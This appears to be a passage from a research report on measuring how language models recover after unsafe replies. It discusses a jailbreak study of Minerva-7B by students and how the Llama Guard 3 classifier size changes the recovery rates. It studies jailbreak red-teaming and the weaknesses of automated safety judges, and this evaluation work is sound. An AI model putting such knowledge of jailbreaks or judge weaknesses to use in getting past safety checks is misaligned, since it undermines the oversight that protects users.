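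The rewording method of Wang and colleagues could directly test whether recovery training partly teaches a model to recognise text it didn't write. Researchers would take unsafe passages the model had written, have another model reword them, and measure recovery from both versions before and after recovery training. A much larger improvement on the reworded passages would show that it does. Training on the model's own latest prefixes, as Self-ReSET does, should largely remove the cue that foreign text provides.

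### How the safety classifier changes the result

Even with no planted text, the measured recovery rate depends on who decides what is unsafe. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, analysed 597 conversations in which master's students tried to jailbreak Minerva-7B, an Italian language model. They counted a recovery whenever a safe reply followed an unsafe one, and labelled every reply with two versions of the same classifier, Llama Guard 3. The second row below follows from their counts:

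| | 1B classifier | 8B classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an unsafe reply | 33.8% | 32.3% |
| Share of those with a recovery | 43% | 34% |
| Conversations with several recoveries | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Average length of misalignment before recovery, in turns | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Average length of recovery, in turns | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The two classifiers found nearly the same number of unsafe conversations, but they differed on how often the model recovered and how long the recovery lasted. The larger classifier agreed with human labels on 69.5% of conversations, compared with 77.1% for the smaller one, so its results aren't necessarily more accurate.

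Recovery is especially sensitive to labelling errors because it depends on the order of the labels. Suppose a model gives three unsafe replies in a row, and the classifier catches the first but has a 20% chance of missing each of the others. It then has a 36% chance of recording a recovery that never happened (1 − 0.8²). A false alarm midway through a safe conversation is just as misleading, because it adds both an unsafe start and a recovery from it.

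These recoveries also differ from those in the rest of this report. The user has already received the unsafe reply, so the harm may be done, and the next reply may be safe only because the user stopped attacking. But many students moved on once an attack had succeeded, so the model had no further turn in which to recover.

Many of the recovery rates in the earlier sections depend on a single automated judge. Two versions of the same classifier differed by nine percentage points here, so a difference of that size between two papers with different judges is weak evidence of which training method works better.
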